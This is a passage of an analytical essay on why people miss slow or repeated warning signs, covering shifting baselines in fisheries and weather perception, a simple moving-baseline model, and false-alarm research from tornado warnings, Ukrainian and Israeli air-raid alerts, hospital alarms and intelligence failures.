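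In a real case, it is fairly easy to rule out that a change went unnoticed. If an analyst wrote that the exercises were getting larger, the analyst and anyone who read the report carefully knew about the growth, and their failure to act must have another cause. The absence of any mention in the records is weaker evidence that nobody noticed, because people may notice something and not think it worth writing down.

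## Shifting baselines and creeping normality

An analyst can report every exercise at the border, note that each is larger than the last, and still find nothing remarkable about one with 3,000 soldiers. The analyst sees the present correctly but compares it with a standard that has risen with the size of the exercises.

In 1995, Daniel Pauly identified the problem of shifting baselines in fisheries science, where a whole profession can gradually get used to losing species even though nobody has misjudged the fish in front of them. In a later essay in The Solutions Journal, he extended the idea from nature to society, arguing that each generation commonly ignores the starting points of earlier ones.

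### Generational and personal amnesia

In 2009 Papworth and colleagues distinguished two forms of the problem. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. At the border post, a good handover file might correct a new officer's generational amnesia, but it would help less with a veteran's personal amnesia, because the veteran sees no reason to read it.

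Generational amnesia should appear in survey data as a difference between older and younger people's accounts of the past, and personal amnesia as people reporting no change when they were present during a documented one.

In 2005, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues published an early survey of 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Fishery resources there had fallen by at least 60 percent in 50 years, according to Soga and Gaston. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although that time was still within living memory.

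The counts of species and sites are weaker evidence than the young fishers' belief that large fish had never been common, which is closer to what Pauly described. A fisher with 50 years at sea has had more time to see stocks collapse than one with ten, and would name more depleted species even if both had perfect memories.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a survey in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, that found a similar belief. Among older fishermen who used beach seines (nets hauled in from the shore), 73 percent considered one species of shark overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. The fishermen had also gradually switched to species that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait, so a full net did not mean that the old stocks had survived.

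### The missing historical record

The older fishers may remember their best catches and forget the poor ones, or they may work in different waters from younger crews. Without a separate record of the fish, researchers cannot tell from a survey whether younger fishers are unaware of a real decline or older fishers are misremembering the past. Papworth and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to establish that the environment had changed, and that people's reports were consistent with the biological data, before diagnosing a shifting baseline.

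Many studies cannot fully meet that standard. In Baja California, only fishers over 55 perceived a drastic fall in grouper numbers, according to *An interdisciplinary approach to evaluate the status*. The few measurements available there show a trend toward fewer and smaller fish, so the older fishers were probably right that numbers fell, but the data are too limited to confirm that the fall was drastic. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* improves on a simple list of lost species because its interviews covered the same period for every fisher. Older fishers there tended to report a steeper decline since 1970 than younger ones. The study also converted the interviews into a time series that researchers can compare with known trends.

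Good records often start too late to help. Soga and Gaston cite an analysis showing that most European schemes for monitoring biodiversity began late in the 20th century, when human pressure on nature had already passed half its current level. Historians and ecologists have been working to fill such gaps. In *Systematic review of global historical marine ecology*, del Valle, Hayes and colleagues examined 543 articles that reconstruct the past state of the sea from sources including Roman texts and 20th-century catch records. Only 54 percent produced quantitative results. Holiday snapshots also provide evidence of change. In photographs of trophy fish taken at Key West, Florida, the average catch shrank from an estimated 19.9 kilograms in 1956 to 2.3 kilograms in 2007.

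British birds allow a better test, because researchers can compare people's impressions with national population trends. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* used a large online questionnaire about ten species. The answers showed generational amnesia, as Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports. A few participants also showed personal amnesia, because they knew fairly well how common the birds were today but remembered no change. Older people were more likely to know that the house sparrow and the tree pipit had declined and to support conservation, but the researchers did not find this pattern for the common cuckoo, which is also in trouble.

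*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, a related study on conservation management, compared people with different amounts of experience. Experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought six bird species were now, could become or ought to be. A larger sample might have detected an effect, but by the study's calculations it would be too small to matter much in practice.

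Soga and Gaston list supporting cases from Indonesia, Tanzania, Bolivia and Alaska as well as Mexico and Britain. They searched broadly to limit publication bias but did not do a formal systematic review, so readers cannot tell from their list how many studies looked for a shifting baseline and found none. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* that current approaches have limitations, and recommended balancing people's perceptions with other kinds of evidence. Overall, generational amnesia is well supported in some fishing communities and less consistently supported elsewhere. There is much less evidence for personal amnesia.

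### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Researchers can measure how quickly a population's sense of normal weather changes because they have temperature records, whereas most fishery studies lack a comparable record of past conditions. For *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those containing weather words in each county and week.

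The researchers used each county's average temperature for the same week of the year in 1981–1990 as a reference. Temperatures had since changed more in some places and seasons than in others, so they could compare how much people posted about a given departure from the reference when it was new with how much they posted when it had recurred for years. They controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

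In the coldest quarter of the data, a week that was colder than the reference drew extra comment. After more than five years in a row of such cold, it no longer did. People seemed to be comparing the weather with what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. Moore and colleagues express this baseline as a weighted average,

$$\tilde{B}_y = \sum_{k=2}^{8} w_k T_{y-k},$$

where $T_{y-k}$ is the temperature in the same week *k* years ago and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. The years from two to four back carried the most weight. Comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, but that estimate is less precise. It also became smaller and more uncertain when the researchers included dry places.

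Habituation could also explain why people stop remarking on heat. But counties that had recently been warmer than the reference also commented *more* on cold weather, and counties that had recently cooled commented more on warmth. A response to heat that had merely worn out would not make cold more surprising, whereas a standard that had moved up would. (Sokolov's theory of habituation, in which the brain compares each event with a stored model, might predict the same thing. On that theory, habituation and a shifting baseline are hard to separate.)

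To check whether people had simply adapted to the heat, for instance by buying air conditioners, the researchers scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure. People commented less on the weather even though it was no less unpleasant, which Moore and colleagues call a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal story.

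The main weakness of the study is that Twitter posts measure what people think is worth saying. Someone may know that summers are hotter than they were in 1990 and see no reason to post about it. News coverage may also influence what people post, although media organizations sent less than 5 percent of the posts in a sample the researchers inspected. The results also cover only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may not get used to floods, fires and storms so easily, so the result may not extend to dramatic military events.

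### Creeping normality

In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, the geographer Jared Diamond describes "creeping normalcy", a term he says politicians use for a slow trend hidden by large fluctuations. Each year is only slightly worse than the one before, so people lower their idea of normal without noticing. Decades may pass before someone realizes how much better things used to be. Diamond suggests that this made it hard for the medieval Greenlanders to recognize that their climate was cooling, and for the Maya of the Yucatán to recognize that theirs was drying. He included the argument in his 2005 book *Collapse*.

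Creeping normality is an idea about history rather than a finding. Nobody can survey medieval Greenlanders about what they considered a normal winter, and a society that fails to respond to a change may still have noticed it. Diamond says the most common failure may be that societies do not even try to solve a problem they have perceived, often because some people profit from it. Creeping normality could make societies less likely to notice a problem or to try to solve it.

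The border exercises can illustrate Diamond's point about fluctuations. Suppose the sentries' counts have a random error of about 10 percent (one standard deviation) and the true number grows by 5 percent a month. The count would then be lower than the previous month's more than a third of the time. To an officer who compared only neighboring months, the force would seem to keep growing and shrinking. Comparing counts taken 12 months apart would almost always show the growth.

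### A simple model of a moving baseline

A few lines of algebra show how a moving baseline can hide a change of any size. Let *x* be the level that people observe and *b* the level they regard as normal. In each period, the baseline moves a fraction α of the way toward the observed level:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha\,(x_t - b_t)$$

People react to the felt gap, $g = x - b$. If *x* rises by *r* in every period, then

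$$g_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,g_t + r.$$

The rise in *x* widens the gap by *r*, while the baseline closes a fraction α of it. Once these two amounts are equal, the gap stops growing, at

$$g = \frac{r}{\alpha}.$$

With *r* = 1 and α = 0.2, the felt gap is 1 after the first period, then 1.8, then 2.44, and it approaches 5. An alarm set at a gap of 8 never goes off, even if *x* eventually rises by 100 or 1,000 in total. To trigger it, *x* would have to rise by more than 1.6 per period (0.2 × 8) or jump suddenly. The officers in this model believe they are watching the level of the threat, but in the long run they respond only to how fast it grows.

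The experience that makes up the baseline is on average 1/α periods old. The settled gap is therefore the growth over that average age, and this also holds for other kinds of weighted average. In the Twitter study, the baseline consists of weather from two to eight years earlier. If temperatures rose steadily by 0.05°C a year, the felt anomaly would settle between 0.1°C and 0.4°C, however long the warming lasted.

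Moore and colleagues made the same kind of calculation with 40 simulations of the US climate up to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The warming was very large relative to a fixed baseline of 1981–2010, but stayed only slightly above zero relative to the moving one. With the moving baseline, an average of 26 percent of years would have felt cooler than normal.

Many threats grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The model still works if people perceive growth on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 1,000 soldiers to 2,000 feels like the same step as going from 2,000 to 4,000. The logarithm of the baseline then moves toward the logarithm of the observed level. The ratio of the observed level to the baseline approaches $e^{r/\alpha}$, where *r* is now the monthly rise in the natural logarithm of *x*. For something that doubles every six months, *r* is ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.116.

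| Growth of the observed level | Present compared with normal, α = 0.2 a month | Present compared with normal, α = 0.05 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a month, as at the border | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Doubling every year | 1.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Doubling every six months | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| Doubling every three months | 3.2 times | 102 times |

Something that doubles every six months is 1,024 times larger after five years. If people's baseline moves 20 percent of the way toward the current level each month, it would still feel only about 1.8 times normal, the same as in the second year. With a slower baseline, it would feel about 10 times normal, but only after several years, because the perceived difference would take longer to level off.

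Suppose the general in the border example will call up reserves when an exercise feels twice as large as normal. With α = 0.2, no exercise ever feels that large, and with α = 0.05, the felt ratio is just under two in the month when the troops cross.

These results depend on the logarithmic scale. If the general reacted to the absolute difference in soldiers, steady percentage growth would eventually exceed any alarm threshold, because the difference from the baseline would keep growing. The model also assumes that there is no fixed number of soldiers at which the force becomes dangerous. A general who knows that 3,000 soldiers can take the crossing has a reason to act at 3,000, even if a force that size feels normal.

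In a Wilson Center report on slow threats, David Rejeski, a researcher there, suggests that politicians and the public can miss social and economic changes slower than about 2 to 3 percent a year. Deforestation and US population growth, at about 1 percent a year, attract little notice, while college tuition and health care costs, rising at more than 6 percent, make headlines. His estimate fits the model. If baselines moved by a quarter of the gap each year, growth of 2.5 percent would feel about 10 percent above normal, so Rejeski's threshold would mean that people ignore gaps smaller than 10 percent. But the examples are poor evidence for a threshold, since tuition and medical bills also cost people money directly.

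Nobody has measured α for officers watching an army, and the weather study allows two very different guesses. If baselines depend on elapsed time, one formed two to eight years ago is too slow to hide a two-year buildup. In the final month, the sentries would still be comparing 3,200 soldiers with about 1,000. But people experience a given calendar week only once a year, so five years of unusual weather in that week are only five exposures. If baselines depend on the number of exposures, five monthly exercises might be enough to shift them, which would put α near 0.2 a month.

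### Staff turnover in an agency

An organization's baseline can move even if none of its members forget anything. Suppose every officer permanently judges what is normal by the first exercise they see. If newcomers replace 5 percent of the staff each month, the office's average baseline moves about 5 percent of the way toward current conditions. The turnover rate therefore plays the same role as α in the model.

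Forgetting and turnover also combine. If 5 percent of the staff leave each month and the baselines of those who stay also move by 5 percent, the office's combined α is 0.0975. The office as a whole would settle into seeing the exercises at the border as about 1.65 times normal, compared with 2.65 times if nobody left.

With fixed postings, the length of the posting limits how much of the growth an officer can see. If officers serve for two years and arrive at staggered times, the average officer has been there for 12 months and has seen the exercise grow by about 80 percent. With one-year postings, the average falls to six months and about 34 percent. A generation at such a post lasts only one posting, compared with decades at a fishery, so within two years nobody there would remember the first exercise.

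This calculation treats the office as an average of its members, but in a real office some members have more influence than others. A long-serving analyst may persuade everyone else, or a new commander may overrule that analyst. Newcomers can also help, since they are not yet used to the exercises and may find them alarming compared with their last post. Unlike most young fishers, they also inherit files, and if they read the old logs and adopt the old standard, turnover need not move the baseline.

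An organization that has old records may not use them. Historical records of the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea, describe human exploitation from before the 16th century and a long decline in fish. According to Soga and Gaston, officials developed its conservation targets using only present-day data.

An investigator could look for the same problem in an agency by asking officers to say, without checking the files, how large the exercise was two years ago and what size they consider normal. Newcomers who overestimate the earlier size would be showing generational amnesia, and veterans who do so would be showing personal amnesia. An officer who correctly remembers 1,000 but considers 3,000 normal would be showing creeping normality, unless the officer has a good reason to think the larger exercises are harmless.

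## False alarms and reasoned distrust of warnings

People who ignore repeated warnings may have drawn the right conclusion from what followed the earlier ones. An officer may have good reason to see nothing unusual in 3,000 soldiers at the border if the soldiers have gone home every time before. The first three explanations, by contrast, mostly concern limits in the observer, such as fading attention or a poor memory of how the border used to look.

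### The cost-loss rule

Even someone who reasons perfectly should ignore some warnings, because precautions cost something. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent if the event came, and *p* the probability of the event. Taking the precaution costs *C* either way, while skipping it costs *pL* on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

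In the cost-loss rule, *L* includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, so *L* is small when the shelter is ten minutes away and the missile will land in two.

Responding to warnings can take a lot of time and lead to injuries. Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, which *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* values at $2.7 billion a year. Ynetnews' *Over 2,000 Israelis injured rushing to shelters* (2026) reports that 2,138 people went to hospital after getting hurt on the way to a protected space between the start of the war with Iran and March 30, 2026. In parts of Kyiv, the nearest shelter is at least ten minutes away, according to the Ukrainian outlet Texty. The city had over 500 alarms in 2025, according to New Lines' *How the Sound of Drones Inflicts Psychological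 Trauma in Ukraine*. A resident who lived ten minutes from a shelter and went every time would have spent more than 160 hours that year getting there and back.

### What 13 harmless signals show

Suppose the army at the border sends the same 1,000 soldiers every month, and the officers have sounded the alarm 13 times without an attack. The chance that the next alarm is real depends partly on what they believed at the start. One simple assumption is an even prior, which treats every possible attack rate *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A rate of *q* produces 13 quiet exercises in a row with probability $(1-q)^{13}$, so low rates fit the record much better than high ones. Averaging over all the rates, and giving more weight to those that fit better, yields

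$$P(\text{next is real}) = \frac{\int_0^1 q(1-q)^{13}\,dq}{\int_0^1 (1-q)^{13}\,dq} = \frac{1/210}{1/14} = \frac{1}{15},$$

or about 7 percent. After *n* quiet signals, the same calculation gives 1/(*n* + 2).

If the probability of an attack is 1/15, a precaution is still worth taking when the avoidable loss is more than 15 times its cost. Suppose calling up reserves costs $2 million and would save $40 million in an attack. The call-up is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 5 percent. The general should therefore call up the reserves for the fourteenth exercise, even though the first 13 call-ups achieved nothing, because doing nothing would cost about $2.7 million on average.

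A person can therefore have reason to believe a warning less without having reason to ignore it. Before the first exercise, the chance of an attack is 1/2 under the even prior. The 13 false alarms lower it to 1/15, but this changes the right decision only if *C*/*L* is between those two numbers.

The general should eventually stop preparing, because after 19 quiet exercises the chance of an attack is 1/21, which is below 5 percent. In the border story the attack comes at the 25th gathering, so a general who followed the rule exactly would be caught unprepared, but that would not prove the general had reasoned badly.

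The result also depends on the starting belief, and 50 percent is high for a routine exercise. An officer might start at 10 percent and hold that view as firmly as if it came from eight earlier quiet exercises. After 13 more, this officer would put the chance at 1/23, or about 4 percent, and would not call up the reserves.

The first false alarm lowers the chance that the next alarm is real from 1/2 to 1/3, while the thirteenth only lowers it from 1/14 to 1/15. Habituation also weakens responses most in the first few repetitions, so investigators cannot distinguish it from reasoned distrust by the shape of the decline.

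People can also take partial precautions. As the chance of a real attack falls, it may make sense to wait in a hallway instead of walking to a metro shelter. A study that counted only the people in shelters would treat those waiting in hallways as having ignored the siren.

### Alarms that an adversary produces on purpose

The 1/15 figure assumes that each exercise carries the same risk and that nobody chose which ones would be harmless. This is reasonable for tornadoes, whose timing doesn't depend on whether people still take shelter. But an army can hold harmless exercises so that the other side relaxes.

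Suppose the general thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the neighbor is staging harmless exercises and will attack at the fourteenth, and a 90 percent chance that it will never attack. The first 13 exercises will be quiet either way, so they are not evidence for either possibility. The chance of an attack at the fourteenth is still 10 percent, and calling up the reserves is worth the money. If the neighbor planned to attack at the fifty-first exercise instead, 50 quiet ones would be just as uninformative.

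Egypt's yearly exercises before the 1973 war exploited the distrust of warnings that false alarms create, and Israel's false alarms in 2023, before the Hamas attack of October 7, raise the same problem. A general watching such exercises would learn more by looking for things a staged exercise would probably leave out, such as ammunition for a long campaign.

An adversary can also make precautions too burdensome to keep up. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia refuses to activate air raid sirens during attacks for absurd reasons* (2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service that the occupation authorities in Crimea decided not to respond to every drone, because the alert would otherwise last 22 hours a day. The claim comes from one side in the war and does not show that Ukraine sends drones for this purpose, though frequent drone flights would have this effect regardless of intent.

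### Separating distrust from habituation

In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. The weaker response may be reasonable, or it may go further than the warnings' record of accuracy justifies. To separate this effect from habituation, researchers need to repeat a warning equally often for two groups and vary only whether it proves true.

In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, wild Western Australian magpies heard eight alarm calls in a row, either with a snake present or without one. Without a snake, the share of time they spent vigilant fell from 59 percent after the first call to 9 percent after the eighth. With a snake, it fell from 72 percent to 56 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. Repetition alone therefore did not make the birds ignore the calls. However, the sight of the snake may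 have kept them alert regardless of what they had learned about the calls.

The evidence from people is less consistent. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 work is a standard reference for the idea that false alarms make people complacent. But in one of the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored warning sounds about road hazards whether or not the sounds were highly reliable. Several earlier simulator studies found that drivers comply less with systems that give more false alarms, while others found little difference.

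### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) puts this difference at 29 to 40 percent, citing Simmons and Sutter. But casualties measure people's responses only indirectly, and they cannot show whether people distrusted the warnings or had got used to them.

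Trainor and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews asking people what they had done during 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of each event. Only 11 percent of the sampled numbers produced an interview. The researchers compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings over about three years that were not followed by a tornado. For each additional percentage point in that ratio, the odds that a person sheltered rather than did nothing were about 5 percent lower.

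People's impressions of how often false alarms occurred did not reliably match the county's record. Almost 65 percent rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50 percent. The actual ratio did not predict people's ratings once the researchers controlled for other factors, and the ratings did not predict who took action.

This is some evidence against reasoned distrust, which would normally involve believing that warnings are often false. But it does not rule out reasoned distrust, because the question was how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. People in a county with two warnings a year, both false, could correctly say that false alarms are rare. The actual ratio is also weaker evidence than 804 interviews might suggest, because these people lived in only 17 areas, which may have differed in other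 ways that affect sheltering.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in surveys of about 4,150 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings in a county predicted protective action. People who *perceived* more false alarms were slightly more likely to act, possibly because people who worry about tornadoes pay more attention to warnings and so notice more of the false ones. After a false alarm, people felt more relief and gratitude than they had during the warning, and their anger did not change significantly.

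The two surveys differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent event in a few places. Lim and colleagues covered far more counties, but false alarm ratios there averaged nearly 90 percent, leaving fewer places with accurate warnings for comparison. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) instead measured trust itself. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, they linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker responses to future warnings. Reasoned distrust would produce this pattern, but the future warnings were hypothetical.

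The size of the effect matters because forecasters who reduce false alarms also miss more real threats. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. False alarms fell from 73 to 70 percent of warnings, but the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned about fell from 75 to 58 percent. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if such a small reduction in false alarms makes people much more likely to shelter.

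### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine and Israel

The largest field test of the two explanations is Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak's *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023). They used location data from 17 million mobile devices to measure how far people moved in the minutes around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts between March and September 2022. People moved a lot after alerts in the first months, but much less by the summer.

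They first checked whether people had found other ways to protect themselves. Altitude readings from phones showed that people were also going underground less. Ukrainians can shelter at home by putting two walls between themselves and the street, but the response fell just as much among people who were at least 100 meters from home throughout the alert.

Van Dijcke and colleagues tested for distrust by dividing alerts by how many recent alerts in the area had been false. If people were learning from false alarms, their response should have declined less where there were fewer of them, but it declined about as much in both groups. The researchers then divided alerts by how much time people in the area had recently spent under alert. At first this made no difference, but later the response fell more where people had been under alert for longer. They conclude that the main cause of the decline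 was alert fatigue.

This is good evidence that people did not closely track the local false alarm rate. It is weaker evidence against reasoned distrust in general, because an alert can be correct for a region while almost everyone in it remains safe. The researchers estimate that movement after alerts prevented 1,617 casualties, or about one for every two alerts. Someone who sheltered dozens of times without seeing any damage could reasonably lower their estimate of their personal risk, even if every alert had been accurate.

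An hour in a basement is harder to bear after a week of interrupted work and sleep, so the cost-loss rule also predicts a weaker response where people have spent more time under alert. The data cannot show whether people had stopped reacting to the sound or had decided that sheltering was too disruptive to continue.

Before some important national holidays, the government also issued nationwide warnings that it had highly credible intelligence about Russian operations. On those days, the response to ordinary alerts was about 50 percent stronger than was usual for that period. (This figure comes from the paper's detailed results; its overview has "nearly twice as large".) People who were merely tired should not have recovered so easily. Better information could explain the recovery, but so could dishabituation, in which an unusual announcement can restore the response to a familiar siren.

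Whatever caused the decline, Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people could have avoided another 8 to 15 percent of the observed civilian casualties by continuing to respond as they had at first. Staying put was not necessarily a mistake for each person, because the cost-loss rule applies to one person's costs and risks, whereas the government sees the total.

Israel has tried to keep its alerts credible by warning fewer people unnecessarily. It had 25 alert zones in 2006 and now has 1,700, according to This is Beirut's *In Israel, an Alert System Upgraded with Every New War*. If each missile threatened one zone of average size, 68 times fewer people would have to shelter. The Home Front Command, the military's civil defense body, also waits to sound the siren until it can calculate a rocket's path with high certainty. Israel National News reports that sounding it sooner could give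 some places more time. People in central Israel, for example, could get two and a half minutes instead of a minute and a half. The shorter notice makes each precaution less effective, which partly offsets the benefit of a more believable siren.

Frequent alerts have not led most Israelis to abandon official advice. The medical essay *Ninety Second Nation* (2026) counts more than 60,000 rocket alerts since October 7, 2023. In a survey by the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute (2026), about two-thirds of respondents still followed the official guidance on when to leave a protected space. The question was about leaving, so it does not show how many people went in.

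### Hospital alarms

Researchers call the effect of frequent hospital alarms on staff *alarm fatigue*, but the term often combines distrust and habituation. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* defines it as desensitization in which false or unimportant alarms condition staff to distrust or ignore later ones. It also reports that only 10 to 20 percent of clinical alarms require any intervention. Someone who ignores an alarm may therefore be right, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating every dismissed alert as a sign of fatigue. A doctor who dismisses an alert may have seen a duplicate or known of an exception.

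In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to determine whether clinicians ignore alerts because they become desensitized or because the alerts are uninformative. They examined about 1.3 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians in and around New York City received between 2010 and 2013. Desensitization should have made clinicians accept a new reminder less and less often in the months after its introduction. If uninformative alerts were the problem, clinicians should have accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient.

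The second prediction held. For every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10 percent less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline. But a repeat about the same patient is both less informative and more familiar, so habituation could also explain why clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. The paper also cites a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

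In surveys, hospital staff tend to blame false alarms for reduced attention or response to alarms, but these surveys record only what people think affects them. In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a survey of 92 staff in São Paulo, 85 percent of nurses and 70 percent of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between German nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Simple habituation would predict more fatigue in nurses who worked more days, but with only 70 nurses the study could have missed a moderate difference.

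Interviews suggest that both processes can occur in the same person. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some had not noticed alerts at all. Others had read an alert carefully the first time, judged it irrelevant and dismissed it unread after that. The first judgment may have been correct, but a doctor who no longer reads an alert cannot tell when it has become relevant.

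The same problem can arise with a single patient. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive care nurse described silencing an alarm that had sounded continuously for a patient who had been in the unit for several days. Another described a colleague who missed a drop in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm was off. The patient survived, but the recovery was "less than ideal".

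### Near misses and explained false alarms

A near miss, such as a missile that hits the building next door, should strengthen people's response to warnings under either explanation. An official of Israel's Home Front Command told The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* that people tend to comply more after nearby hits. Reuters' *After narrow escape, air raid sirens spark panic for a Kyiv child* (2026) describes a six-year-old who began to panic at sirens after a blast hit her apartment.

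The two explanations differ in how long the effect should last. With an even prior and 13 false alarms, one real attack raises the estimated chance that an alarm is real from 1/15 to 1/8. It would then take another 14 false alarms to lower the estimate to 1/15 again, whether they came in a week or a year. If the explosion had only raised people's general arousal, the effect should fade with time, even if no sirens sounded. Researchers could test this by comparing neighborhoods that had similar strikes but different numbers of alerts afterwards.

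Some of the Australian doctors became more careful after making an error, but their old habits were likely to return. One explained that when "it hasn't happened for a long time," the brain becomes complacent again. That fits both accounts, since the doctor had seen more harmless alerts and more time had passed.

False alarms with a known cause can help distinguish reasoned distrust from simple habituation. If people learn that a warning was false because of an unusual mistake, they have little reason to doubt the next one, but they have still heard one more alarm. If reasoned distrust explains their weaker response, the response should drop less after an explained false alarm than after an unexplained one. Under simple habituation, it should drop equally after both.

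The US National Weather Service does not tell the public when a tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. In the interviews by Trainor and colleagues, 41 percent of people defined a false alarm as a justified warning that did not come true, and 35 percent as a warning issued without good reason. Which definition people gave did not significantly predict whether they took action. This is weak evidence that explaining false alarms makes no difference, because the researchers asked only for a general definition and did not explain any particular alarm.

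On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misclassified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, some of whom had received the alert. Most remained willing to follow earthquake alerts, even though this one, the first ever sent to the Israeli public, was false and came after a year of near-daily missile alerts. They were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts.

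The survey measured only what people said they would do, and it covered a single false alarm, so it cannot show the effect of dozens. A stronger test would be to send an explanation to a random half of the people who had received a false alarm, then use phone data to compare how many in each half took shelter at the next alarm.

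## Prior beliefs and organizations as the main cause

False alarms give officers a reason to doubt the next warning. A firm belief about the neighboring army can have the same effect on its own. If everyone at headquarters is sure that the neighbor will never attack, they can accept a report of 3,000 soldiers as accurate and put the number down to a bigger training budget.

If most warnings fail because of prior beliefs and organizations, recalibration is only a minor cause. The best evidence for this view is that the warning signs so often turn up in the files afterwards. Before the 1973 war, officials disregarded warning indicators because they contradicted finished intelligence reports that played down the chance of war, according to a note in Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). The Israeli military reportedly had a document describing an invasion much like the one on October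 7, 2023, more than a year before Hamas carried it out. Officers dismissed the plan as "aspirational", as Michel Wyss recounts in CTC Sentinel (2024). Habituation and change blindness cannot explain much in such cases, because people noticed the signs and wrote them down.

### Fitting new information to old beliefs

Heuer (1999) wrote *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* to explain psychological research to fellow CIA analysts. The chapter *Perception* describes a series of drawings that change almost imperceptibly from a man into a woman. People who see only a middle drawing are equally likely to see either. Those who start at the man's end go on seeing a man long after a fresh observer would see a woman, and those who start at the other end have the opposite bias. Heuer concludes that people fit new information to the image they already have, and that this is why gradual change often goes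 unnoticed.

The drawings are weaker evidence for the effect of prior beliefs than they seem, because serial dependence, the bias that made a slowly aging face look younger than it was, could produce the same result without any belief. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling people that the middle drawing shows a man, without showing them any of the other drawings.

A playing-card experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman avoids this problem, because nothing in it changes gradually. They briefly showed people pictures of cards, including some red spades and black hearts. People took longer to recognize the altered cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Knowing that such cards existed helped, but people still recognized them more slowly and less accurately than ordinary cards.

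In another experiment, blurred photographs of everyday objects, such as a fire hydrant, slowly came into focus. People who started with a blurrier picture, or looked at the blur for longer, needed a sharper image before they could identify the object. Heuer suggests that they made an early guess and grew more confident in it. If the same is true of intelligence work, an analyst who has followed a problem since the evidence was unclear may be at a disadvantage compared with a minister who comes to it later.

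Organizations give analysts further reasons to keep an early judgment. Customers want an interpretation within two or three days of an event, and once an analyst has put one in writing, both the analyst and the agency have a stake in it. The CIA's *Combating Mindset* adds that units producing intelligence tend to favor analysts with many ready explanations over those who are merely good at technical analysis. But it also says that a mind-set based on hard work is usually reliable.

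An adversary can exploit a target's prior beliefs. Heuer argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that deception seldom fails when it builds on what the target already believes. Even leaks do little harm to the deceiver, because the target usually interprets them to fit those beliefs. This could explain how attackers achieved surprise even when they expected someone to see their preparations.

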